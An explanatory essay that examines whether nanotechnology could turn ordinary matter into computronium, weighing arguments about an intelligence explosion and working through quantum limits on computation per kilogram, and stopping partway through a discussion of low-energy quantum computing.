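# Whether nanotechnology and programmable matter could make ordinary matter computational at scale

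## What does it mean for ordinary matter to become computational?

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices whose parts measure roughly one to a hundred nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence expect it to produce matter that computes all the way through, so that a brick or a tank of seawater could become a computer of the same mass. The hypothetical ideal, matter arranged to compute as much as possible for its mass, is called computronium. These writers often say that the extra computing power would drive an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each improvement speeds up the next.

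Existing computers are far from that picture. The transistors in a modern chip, the tiny electrical switches it uses to compute, sit in a layer less than a thousandth as thick as the silicon wafer beneath them, and most of a data centre's mass is steel, copper and concrete.

The switches handle bits. A bit is a choice between two alternatives, usually written 0 and 1. Any object with two lasting states that a user can tell apart can store one. A light switch, for example, can use up for 0 and down for 1, or the reverse. A logic operation turns input bits into an output bit by a fixed rule. NOT swaps 0 and 1; AND gives 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Long chains of these operations add numbers, sort lists and run programs. A machine is universal if, with enough time and memory, it can do any computation that any other computer can.

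A sheet of identical square cells can perform any computation, even if each cell has only two states and interacts only with its four edge neighbours. A computing material could therefore repeat one simple unit, as a crystal does, with the complexity in the program rather than in the design of each point.

### Does a stone already compute?

On one view, matter needs no conversion because it already computes. Any object has a set of possible states and moves between them according to physical laws, which is all a computer does. The MIT physicist Norman Margolus comes close to this view on his research page, where he points out that a finite system with finite energy has only finitely many distinct states and changes between them at a finite rate, which makes all physical systems "close kin to digital computers".

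Physical processes can be related to computation without being computation, though. In *When does a physical system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013) argue that the claim that all physical processes are computation is either false or empty. Their hard cases include a folding protein, a dog catching a stick and a stone sitting on the floor. If every physical process counts as computation, then "computation" is only another name for "physical process", and we learn nothing about a stone by saying that it computes.

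They propose a test instead. Let p be the physical state of a device, R the code that gives a state its meaning (high voltage for 1, low voltage for 0), H what the device physically does, and C the calculation that the user wants. The device can stand in for the calculation when

|R(H(p)) − C(R(p))| < ε

for some small tolerance ε. In words: let the device run and then decode its final state, or decode its starting state and do the sum on paper, and the two answers agree closely enough. Once engineers have tested this agreement on many inputs, the user can skip the paper. To add 01 and 10, a user sets voltages that stand for the two numbers, lets the circuit settle, and reads off voltages that stand for 11. Horsman and colleagues therefore require a well-tested theory of the device, a code that works for both input and output, at least one basic operation, and agreement between the two routes.

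A stone does not count as a computer, even though its changes can be labelled as a calculation. Suppose someone records a stone passing from one microscopic state to another, then draws up a table in which the earlier state means "01 + 10" and the later one means "11". According to the table, the stone has added two numbers. But the person had to know the answer to write the table, and cannot use it for the next sum, because nobody can put the stone into a chosen microscopic state, make it follow a known sequence of steps, or read its final state. A calculator's code is fixed in advance, and the same code works for sums that nobody has yet worked out.

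Although this account of computing includes a user, Horsman and colleagues argue that whether anything encodes and decodes information is a fact open to investigation, much as biologists had to establish that the waggle dance of bees carries a message. The user need not be human or conscious. A later paper, *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026), goes further and counts a thermostat as computing, along with the centrifugal governor, the pair of spinning balls that regulated steam engines. In the governor's case, the engine is the user.

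That last result means a system needs very little to compute *something*. I think this matters more here than the stone does, because a governor only ever computes one thing.

Forecasts about computronium depend on it being a general-purpose machine. Anders Sandberg, writing on very large computers, says such a system must be able to turn one arbitrary stored pattern into another with high reliability.

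### Tegmark's account of computronium

The physicist Max Tegmark (2015), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, asks which physical properties a substance needs to do this. His main subject is consciousness, and he treats memory and computronium as warm-up exercises, but his analysis of them doesn't depend on his claims about consciousness. His comparison follows, without those claims.

| Substance | Many long-lived states? | Easy to write to? | Complex dynamics? |
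|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | No | No | Yes |
| Liquid | No | No | Yes |
| Solid | Yes | No | No |
| Memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A material can store information if it has long-lived states. A name engraved on a gold ring is still there years later, whereas a name traced on a pond vanishes within a second. The energy of a storage material has many separate minima, and the material stays in whichever one it occupies. A material with 2ⁿ minima stores n bits. Gold is a poor memory because engraving it takes far more energy than changing the state of a hard drive. A computer also needs complex dynamics, meaning that its next state depends in some complicated way on its present one.

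On this scheme, rock falls short because it keeps its states but doesn't process them in any complex way, and seawater because it changes constantly and doesn't retain its states. Tegmark describes computronium as less ordered than a rigid solid but more ordered than a liquid or a gas.

Computronium would probably have to be built. Nothing in Tegmark's account gives a reason to expect it to form by itself, as ice does when water gets cold enough, so the phrase "state of matter" can mislead. He also mentions only in passing that the dynamics should be "hopefully controllable/programmable", but a useful computer requires this. No one can run a program on a turbulent gas, for example, even though its dynamics are very complex.

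### Where the terms came from

Tegmark credits the word computronium to Margolus and his MIT colleague Tommaso Toffoli. Accounts of the term usually date it to 1991, but a Science News feature, *Computronium*, subtitled "The 'Element' That Imitates", was in print by February 1990. The subtitle fits the early meaning, a medium for simulating other physical things. Later usage is more ambitious. In *Why "Computronium" is really "Unobtanium"*, Gildert describes a substance close to the theoretical limit of computing power, with every atom doing useful computing work. Nothing in existence meets that description. Tegmark's own definition, the most general substance that can process information as a computer, is much less demanding, and the active part of an ordinary chip arguably meets it.

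The meaning of "programmable matter" has changed more. Ball (2014), in *Programmable matter kicks off*, notes that people often trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Toffoli and Margolus. They had in mind a dense array of small computing elements, each communicating only with its nearest neighbours. They modelled it on the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each repeatedly update their state by a rule that depends on the surrounding cells. Bourgeois, Piranda and colleagues, in *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical conjugation*, quote Toffoli's definition. It describes a computer architecture that reflects the constraints of physical matter relevant to "the most efficient use of this matter as a computational medium", but it does not require the matter to move or change shape.

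The restriction to neighbours has a physical reason. Margolus (1993), in *CAM-8*, argues that only designs that copy the locality of physical law can reach the greatest density of computation that physics allows. Influences travel at a limited speed, so long connections are slow, and they also take up room that could hold computing elements. Toffoli and Margolus built the CAM-8 on this plan, and Toffoli (2021) lists it in his CV as an embodiment of programmable matter. In a mailing-list reply about the origin of "computronium", Leitl (1998) quotes a passage in which Margolus predicts that the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future will be "macroscopic crystalline arrays of identical invertible computing elements". Identical elements are easier to design, build, test and control. "Invertible" means that each step can run backwards, which affects how much heat a computer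 must release.

Roboticists then gave the phrase a different meaning. In 2002 Seth Goldstein and Todd Mowry started the claytronics project at Carnegie Mellon University, which aimed to build swarms of tiny robots that cling together to form solid objects of any shape. Bourgeois and colleagues, who work on claytronics, define programmable matter as matter that can change its physical properties, most often its shape, in response to an internal or external action. Each robot in their scheme contains a chip, but its purpose is to help the object take shape, so the project could succeed completely and still produce matter with very little computing power per kilogram.

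A third idea, smart matter, comes from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. In *Controlling Smart Matter*, Hogg and Huberman use the term for materials with many embedded sensors, computers and actuators (parts that push or pull). They model an elastic chain, based on a beam carrying a load that would normally buckle it. Sensors detect each small displacement and actuators push back before it grows, which works because the electronics can run many steps in the time the beam takes to move. The hard part is coordinating the controllers, because those that use only local information react too narrowly, and giving every controller full information becomes impractical as the system grows. Hogg and Huberman therefore favour a hierarchy that passes averaged information up and down. *Quantum Smart Matter* likens the difference between a fixed material and a smart one to that between a custom circuit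 and a general microprocessor. The analogy concerns flexibility, since smart matter can change its stiffness under program control without having much computing power to spare for other uses.

### Three ways to make things small

Nanotechnology covers very different kinds of work. Chipmakers project patterns of light onto silicon and then add or etch away thin layers. This gives them billions of intricate parts, but they don't control the position of most individual atoms. Producers of nanomaterials use chemical processes to grow particles, tubes and films in bulk. They can make carbon nanotubes by the tonne, but those nanotubes aren't arranged into circuits.

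Molecular manufacturing would combine the intricacy of chips with the quantity of bulk chemistry. Machines would make products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions, a proposal the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central technique, mechanosynthesis, forms or breaks chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Nobody has built a factory that works this way, so success in chipmaking or nanomaterials is weak evidence about molecular manufacturing, even though all three are called nanotechnology.

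### Three claims about computing matter

"Matter becoming computational" can mean that everyday objects will contain processors, that factories will mass-produce molecule-sized computers, or that machines will convert rock, oceans or whole planets into computers. Writers easily shift between these claims, but evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Putting processors in everyday objects requires no new physics or new kind of factory, and bank cards and light bulbs already contain them. *Distributed Machine Learning in Materials that Couple Sensing, Actuation, Computation and Communication* (2016) describes more ambitious versions, such as "smart dust" (sensors scattered through an environment) and structures with embedded sensors and actuators. Progress depends on cheap chips, a supply of power, and software that keeps working when parts fail. In *Power Markets for Controlling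 Smart Matter*, for example, Guenther, Hogg and Huberman used a market among the controllers to stabilize an unstable system even when some actuators failed. But in a plaster wall with a thousand embedded chips, only the chips compute, and the wall is still nearly all plaster.

Bulk molecular computers would change the material itself. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each logic element and its share of the wiring took a million atoms, the kilogram would hold 5 × 10¹⁹ elements, about 500 million times the number of transistors in a 100-billion-transistor chip. Engineers would first need a switch that works reliably at that size, which a demonstration of a single molecular switch could show. They would still need a way to assemble enormous numbers of switches with few enough errors for the circuit to tolerate, and a way to bring power and data into the interior of a solid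 block and take heat and results out.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that whole planets could be converted into computers. The writer Warren Ellis quotes a proposal to turn the Moon into a planet-scale supercomputer, and also mentions a character in the novel *Accelerando* who wants to turn all the available "dumb matter into computronium". A sufficiently large industry could in principle build the lunar computer without molecular manufacturing, because rock is rich in silicon and the Moon could be covered with conventional chips, leaving most of the rock underneath as it was. Converting the bulk of a planet is a much stronger claim, and the raw material is often unsuitable. Oxygen and silicon make up roughly three quarters of the mass of the Earth's crust, tightly bound to each other and to metals, while carbon, which many molecular designs use, accounts for only a few hundredths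 of one per cent. Seawater is nearly all hydrogen and oxygen, which on their own form no solid at room temperature. The builders would need machinery that could sort these elements and break their bonds on a planetary scale. It would probably also have to make more of itself, since no existing industry comes near the required size.

Communication delays would keep even a finished planet-sized computer from working like a single chip. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and a processor running at three billion cycles a second completes over a hundred million cycles in that time. Programs that split into nearly independent pieces could use the whole machine, but a computation in which each step needs a result from the far side would run more slowly than it does on a desktop computer today.

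## Why would computing matter lead to an intelligence explosion?

The argument that links computing matter to an intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. Matter can hold far more computation than today's chips do.
2. Nanotechnology can reach much of that capacity.
3. More computation yields more intelligence.
4. Greater intelligence improves the nanotechnology.

Computing matter could lead to an intelligence explosion through a feedback loop in which a more intelligent machine designs better nanotechnology, which is used to build denser computers, which run a still more intelligent machine. This loop requires more computation to yield more intelligence, and whether it does would remain an open question even if physics allowed very dense computers and engineers could build them.

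### Good and Moravec

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965), described the intelligence explosion two decades before Drexler popularised molecular manufacturing. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. This reasoning does not depend on a new kind of matter. Good thought that designing the first such machine would take a better understanding of the brain or of human thought. He also considered machines faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but less imaginative.

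The roboticist Hans Moravec tied machine intelligence to hardware. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he describes the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". He explains how much power they would need in a paper from the same year, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

Moravec's estimate starts from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one part of the image about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions per signal, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴. As a check, he uses Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of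 a computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The numbers agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which Moravec considers plausible but did not measure.

Moravec forecast that machines of this power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s, and he was close. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched in 2025 at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations a second, although an arithmetic operation and an instruction are not quite the same unit. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* had been far too optimistic, concluding that computers could close a million-fold gap with the brain in ten years. He also expected the $1,000 machines to make humanlike robots possible, but those robots have not arrived. Developers train the most capable AI models in data centres with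 vastly more computing power than one graphics card.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, believed existing computers were already sufficient and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than better hardware.

### Kurzweil's version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds all four premises. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he means human-level AI). Nanotechnology would supply dense circuits and tiny robots that scan the brain from inside. AI with access to its own design would then improve itself in ever shorter cycles. Kurzweil defines "the Singularity" as the point when unenhanced people can no longer follow the pace of change, and he predicts it for 2045.

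The book's first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, places these events in a history of the universe. In the first four epochs, information is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then human technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outward from Earth and "saturates" matter and energy, meaning it uses them optimally for computation. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says explicitly that the sixth epoch turns ordinary matter into computronium.

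Kurzweil estimates that one cubic inch of carbon nanotube circuitry would be about 100 million times more powerful than a human brain. He gives this figure in a Q&A about his 2005 book and refers readers to the book for the calculation. He puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate, so the cubic inch would perform about 10²⁴ calculations a second.

That is less dense than it sounds, because Kurzweil expects such circuits to run at about a trillion cycles a second. A trillion units that each finished one calculation per cycle would be enough, and each unit could fill a cube 2.5 micrometres wide, thousands of times the width of a nanotube. It would be harder to build a solid block of working circuits and then to power and cool it.

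Kurzweil calls brain size and computer capacity "enabling factors", and in an earlier talk, *The Singularity*, he concedes that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". He expected scientists to get the software by working out how each region of the brain operates. His version of the argument therefore also assumes that suitable algorithms will be ready when the hardware is.

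### Kurzweil's dates, checked in 2026

| Forecast made in 2005 | Date given | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second | About 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations a second | 2020 | Not reached |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Mid-2020s | Not reached |
| Table-top machines make almost any product by rearranging molecules | 2020s | No such machine exists |
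| A computer passes the Turing test, conversing so well that judges cannot tell it from a person | End of the 2020s | Not yet due |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

The $999 graphics card performs about 1/180 of the forecast 10¹⁶ operations a second. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for the card if each uses only four-bit numbers, which are precise enough for some AI programs. Even by that generous count, the forecast is more than five times too high five years after its date.

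Forecasts built on repeated doubling are sensitive to the doubling time. In 2005, Kurzweil said computing power was doubling "about every year", which by 2023 would have multiplied the amount a dollar buys by roughly 260,000. He now reports an increase of about 11,200 times, or one doubling every sixteen months. That is still very fast growth, but the four extra months per doubling made his forecast too high by a factor of more than twenty after eighteen years.

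Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecasts have held up worse than his AI forecasts. In 2005 he expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, in time for human-level AI at the end of the decade. In his 2024 book he keeps 2029 for the Turing test and 2045 for the Singularity, but he now expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s. On this timetable, human-level AI would arrive before mature nanotechnology and run on ordinary chips.

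### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter thinks computing power may well explode, but doubts that an intelligence explosion must follow. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" to distinguish it from an explosion in intelligence.

A speed explosion could be very abrupt. Hutter quotes an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which builds on work by Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed for every two years of research, and AIs take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Physical limits would end the process before then, and the doublings would come this quickly only if thinking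 were the only slow part of making a faster computer.

Hutter separates growth in the quality of computers from growth in their quantity. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers until it is computronium. In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of the same efficiency. People watching an inward explosion might merely be puzzled by it, but in an outward explosion they would compete with the computers for material.

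To see what the extra computing would achieve, he imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, watched by ordinary humans outside. If someone used the new hardware to run the whole simulation a thousand times faster, the programs would notice no change in their world, because their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. They would have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. If they could see out, the outside world would appear to have slowed down.

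The humans outside see the simulated society speed up. For a while they can record it and play it back in slow motion, but eventually their equipment becomes too slow to keep up. What they can still measure may look like noise, partly because perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random data. Members of the simulated society experience nothing unusual, so neither group observes an intelligence explosion.

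The extra hardware could instead house more inhabitants. A larger society might produce more inventions per year, and Hutter allows that the society as a whole might count as more intelligent, as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. But no individual becomes more intelligent, and he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more people take part.

More computing helps most when an agent speeds up and its environment does not. The agent can then think for longer about each thing it observes, which should lead to better decisions. Hutter suspects this benefit also has a limit, because an agent may be able to work out only so much from a given amount of information.

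That limit affects how much greater intelligence could improve nanotechnology. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would still have to wait for chemical experiments to finish. During a one-day experiment, it would do the equivalent of about 2,700 years of human thinking. It could use that time to run simulations, but the benefit would depend on how far accurate simulation can replace laboratory work.

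### A million times more computing, six more steps

On some problems, even an enormous increase in computing power achieves little. Kurzweil describes one example, the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that searched for proofs by combining axioms. With ten axioms to choose from at each step, there are 10 candidate proofs of one step, 100 of two steps, and 10²⁰ of twenty steps.

He says a 2023 Google Cloud system could run 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At one candidate per operation, it could check every twenty-step proof in about four seconds. The DEC PDP-1, a 1959 computer that ran 100,000 operations a second, could check every five-step proof in one second but would need about 30 million years for the twenty-step proofs. A 260-trillion-fold increase in speed has therefore extended a search lasting a few seconds from five steps to twenty.

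Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a million times faster than Google's would reach twenty-six steps in the same four seconds, up from twenty. Kurzweil's cubic inch of nanotubes would reach only twenty-four. If nanotechnology made computers a thousand times faster every year, the search would advance by three steps a year, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear growth in the length of the proofs.

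Extra computing helps more with other problems. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more computing handles a problem a thousand times larger.

Good judgement can also help more than a faster computer. If a program could rule out eight of the ten axioms at each step, a twenty-step proof would have only 2²⁰ candidates, about a million, and the PDP-1 could check them all in around ten seconds. Mathematicians find long proofs by this kind of selection, since they can't check every possibility.

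The best argument for the third premise, though, is that more computing can improve judgement. Moravec describes how programs for reading printed text became good in the late 1980s, when widely available computers reached ten million instructions a second. Those programs relied on hand-designed detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed a hundred million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Neural networks later made similar gains in speech recognition when they became large enough. These cases show that better hardware can improve what a program learns as well as how fast it runs. But they cover a limited range of problems and machine sizes, so we can't tell from them what 100 million times more computing would do.

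### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

The AI researcher Toby Walsh also separates speed from intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts a remark by the writer Vernor Vinge to observe that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He predicts machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubts that runaway exponential growth in their intelligence will follow.

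Yampolskiy (2017) replies to Walsh in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has run the experiment, and suggests that a dog might learn to play chess decently with thousands of years of training. He also observes that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran fast enough. The processor example works because people have already written speech-recognition programs for it to run. A faster dog would still have to learn to play chess, so the comparison leaves Walsh's point mostly intact.

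Walsh also argues that intelligence may have a ceiling. Any thinking machine is subject to physical limits, such as the speed of light. Complex systems can also have limits that nobody would deduce from physics. He cites Dunbar's number, an estimate based on primate brain size that human social groups have between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that humans are close to the ceiling, but little reason to assume that it is far above us.

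Hutter makes this idea more precise. A child can learn the perfect strategy for noughts and crosses, and no amount of computing can improve on it. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but no practical computer can find it by searching every line to the end, so programs can keep getting better without reaching it. Hutter and Shane Legg have proposed a general measure of intelligence, from zero to one, based on an agent's average success across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the scale but says he cannot rule it out.

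Yampolskiy accepts that limits exist but replies that they may be so far away that machine intelligence could still appear to explode long before reaching them. The two men therefore disagree about how far away the limits are, and neither can measure the distance. Chess offers a little evidence for Yampolskiy, because programs now play far better than any human champion, which shows that the best human players were nowhere near the limit of that game. Nobody knows whether the same is true of designing molecular machines.

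Progress could also fade without reaching any fixed limit of nature. Walsh considers a system in which each improvement is half the size of the last. It can improve forever, but its total gain stays bounded because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …. He is right about the mathematics, but that series grows so slowly that it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 270 million to pass 20. An explosion would need later improvements to arrive much faster or to stop shrinking.

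The objection Walsh and Yampolskiy both take most seriously is that getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving oneself. Walsh wrote in 2016 that better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself, and that people had designed every advance in the method. That evidence is out of date, since AI systems now write much of the code used to develop their successors, but it does not follow that each generation will improve the next by as much. That would require what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. Yampolskiy argues that a superintelligent system would by definition be better than people at AI research, and so would improve its successor if improvement were possible. He adds that this possibility is still speculative, and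 considers the objection probably the strongest one to an intelligence explosion.

Yampolskiy makes a related distinction between adding hardware and inventing it. A system that buys more memory may perform better, but it does not get better at improving itself unless it engineers a faster kind of memory. By the same reasoning, an AI that turned a mountain into copies of its existing chips would gain a great deal of computing power without completing the loop of self-improvement. The added power would also have to improve its molecular engineering enough to produce the next advance in hardware.

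## How much computation does physics allow in a kilogram of matter?

Quantum mechanics limits how fast matter can compute, and the limit depends mainly on how much energy the matter can use. A kilogram converted entirely into energy could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The limit for a kilogram that stays solid is about ten billion times lower, which is still around 10²³ times above the hardware of 2026.

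### Bremermann's limit

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, proposed an early version of the limit, conjecturing that no data-processing system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass, including the mass of its power supply.

His argument supposes that a computer represents bits as energy levels. By Einstein's equation, a machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to divide among its bits, where c is the speed of light. By the uncertainty principle, as he read it, a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot distinguish energies closer together than h/Δt, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each bit therefore needs at least that much energy, and the machine can read at most mc²Δt/h bits in the time Δt. Its rate is at most

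mc²/h bits per second.

For one kilogram this comes to 1.4 × 10⁵⁰, which Bremermann rounded up.

Some calculations are permanently out of reach even at this limit. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, would process fewer than about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has something like 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, so this computer could not play perfectly by checking them all.

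The weak step in the argument is the measurement. The MIT researcher Seth Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that the uncertainty principle limits how quickly one quantum state can turn into a different one, not how quickly someone can measure an energy.

### The Margolus–Levitin bound

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), start from that change of state. They count two states as distinct if a measurement can always tell them apart, a property that physicists call orthogonality. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is a change between distinct states. According to their theorem, a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least

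t = h/4E

to reach a distinct state.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. A quantum state is a blend of components with different energies, and each component oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by h. An equal blend of two components with energies 0 and 2E has an average energy of E. The first component stays still while the second oscillates 2E/h times a second. After half an oscillation, which takes h/(4E), the second component has reversed its sign, making the new state orthogonal to the original. Another half-oscillation restores the original state.

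To prove that no other blend is faster, Margolus and Levitin consider a state whose components have energies Eₙ and weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t has a real part, Σpₙ cos(2πEₙt/h), and an imaginary part, −Σpₙ sin(2πEₙt/h). Both are zero when the two states are orthogonal. They then use the inequality

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x),

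which holds for every x ≥ 0. Setting x = 2πEₙt/h and averaging over the components removes the sine and cosine terms and leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

A bit can therefore flip at most 4E/h times a second. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states can change state at only half that rate, or about 3 × 10³³ times a second for each joule. The factor of two makes little difference to the estimates below, which use the higher rate. Spreading the energy over more logic gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate gets less energy and runs proportionally slower.

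E is the energy above the system's lowest possible energy, so energy that the system cannot release does not count. A block of iron at absolute zero has an enormous rest energy, but it is in its lowest state, so it cannot compute.

Some real devices run at this limit, such as the early quantum computers Lloyd cites, which stored bits in the magnetism of atomic nuclei. They were slow because they used so little energy, about a millionth of an electronvolt per nucleus in a strong magnet. (An electronvolt, 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, is the energy an electron gains from one volt.) Noise keeps other systems below the limit. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that a system can never quite reach it in a "faithful" state, where randomness leaves some chance of finding the system in any of its possible states.

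### A kilogram turned entirely into energy

Lloyd applies the bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its rest energy, mc², is 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the yield of a 21-megaton bomb. If all of it is available for computing, the maximum speed is

4 × (9.0 × 10¹⁶) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second,

or four times Bremermann's limit.

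The laptop's memory depends on how many distinct states that energy could take inside a litre. Lloyd estimates that number by treating the litre as full of radiation, which would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin. This gives a memory of about 2 × 10³¹ bits, each of which can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. A bit would flip billions of times while light crossed the litre, so distant parts of the machine would have to work almost independently.

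No ordinary object is in this condition. Nearly all the energy of a kilogram of rock is in the mass of its particles, and even hydrogen fusion releases less than one per cent of its fuel's mass as energy. The laptop would have to stop being made of atoms to release the rest. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang.

A more general limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

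2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is h/2π. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, some 75 billion times the memory of the ultimate laptop. The bound is so loose because it assumes nothing about what the sphere contains. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* applies it to a single carbon atom and gets about 10⁸ bits, whereas storing even one bit per atom throughout a solid would be a remarkable achievement.

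A black hole does reach the Bekenstein bound. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and a memory of 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five petabytes. It would still run at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, but Lloyd estimates that it would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after at most 10³² operations. Whether anyone could program it or recover an answer depends on unsettled physics.

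Errors would be a serious problem for the one-litre version. To correct an error, a computer has to get rid of the wrong bit, which releases heat. Lloyd assumes that the laptop does this by radiation. At its temperature it could radiate about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits a second, so at full speed it could tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would replace its entire mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. He concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

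His calculation also assumes complete control over every particle in the fireball. He warns at the start of the paper that there is "no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained", however ingenious computer designers become.

### A kilogram that stays solid

The atoms of a solid are joined by chemical bonds with energies of a few electronvolts. A computer made from the solid can't put much more energy than that into each atom without breaking the material apart. One electronvolt per atom is a reasonable round figure, and it gives

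4 × (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) / (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 10¹⁵ operations per second per atom.

At one electronvolt per atom, a kilogram of carbon, which has 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, could perform at most about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second. This is ten billion times lower than the ultimate laptop's limit because one electronvolt is about a ten-billionth of a carbon atom's rest energy.

Even one electronvolt per atom is a generous assumption for the energy available to compute. A kilogram of carbon would then hold eight million joules, about twice what a kilogram of TNT releases. If that energy leaked into random motion of the atoms, it would heat the carbon to roughly 4,000 kelvin, near the temperature at which carbon turns to vapour. The block would stay solid only if nearly all the energy remained in the orderly motion of the computation.

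Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. He assumes that it holds on the order of 10²⁵ nuclei, that each stores one bit, and that electromagnetic interactions between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. The two figures are close, but neither is independent evidence for the other, because both depend on the energy scale of electrons in atoms.

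A solid comes closer to the physical limit on memory than to the limit on speed. At one bit per atom, the kilogram of carbon stores about 1/400,000 as much as the ultimate laptop, and Lloyd expects the memory limit to be easier to approach. But reading one bit from every atom through a single connection at 10¹² bits a second, Lloyd's example rate, would take about 1.6 million years, so the block would need an enormous number of connections working in parallel.

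### Ways around the energy limit

Reaching a distinct state takes at least h/4E, but this does not always mean that an operation takes at least h/4E. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three distinct states.

Jordan's design includes a clock, a set of quantum bits that records how many steps the program has completed. The clock starts as a broad wave spread over many step numbers, and the wave slides forward as the program runs. After each step, the wave still overlaps almost completely with its earlier self, so the machine's overall state barely changes even though the calculation has advanced. Jordan adds dummy steps before and after the program so that the wave starts entirely before the first real step and ends almost entirely beyond the last one. The longer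 the program, the more operations the machine performs per second for each unit of energy.

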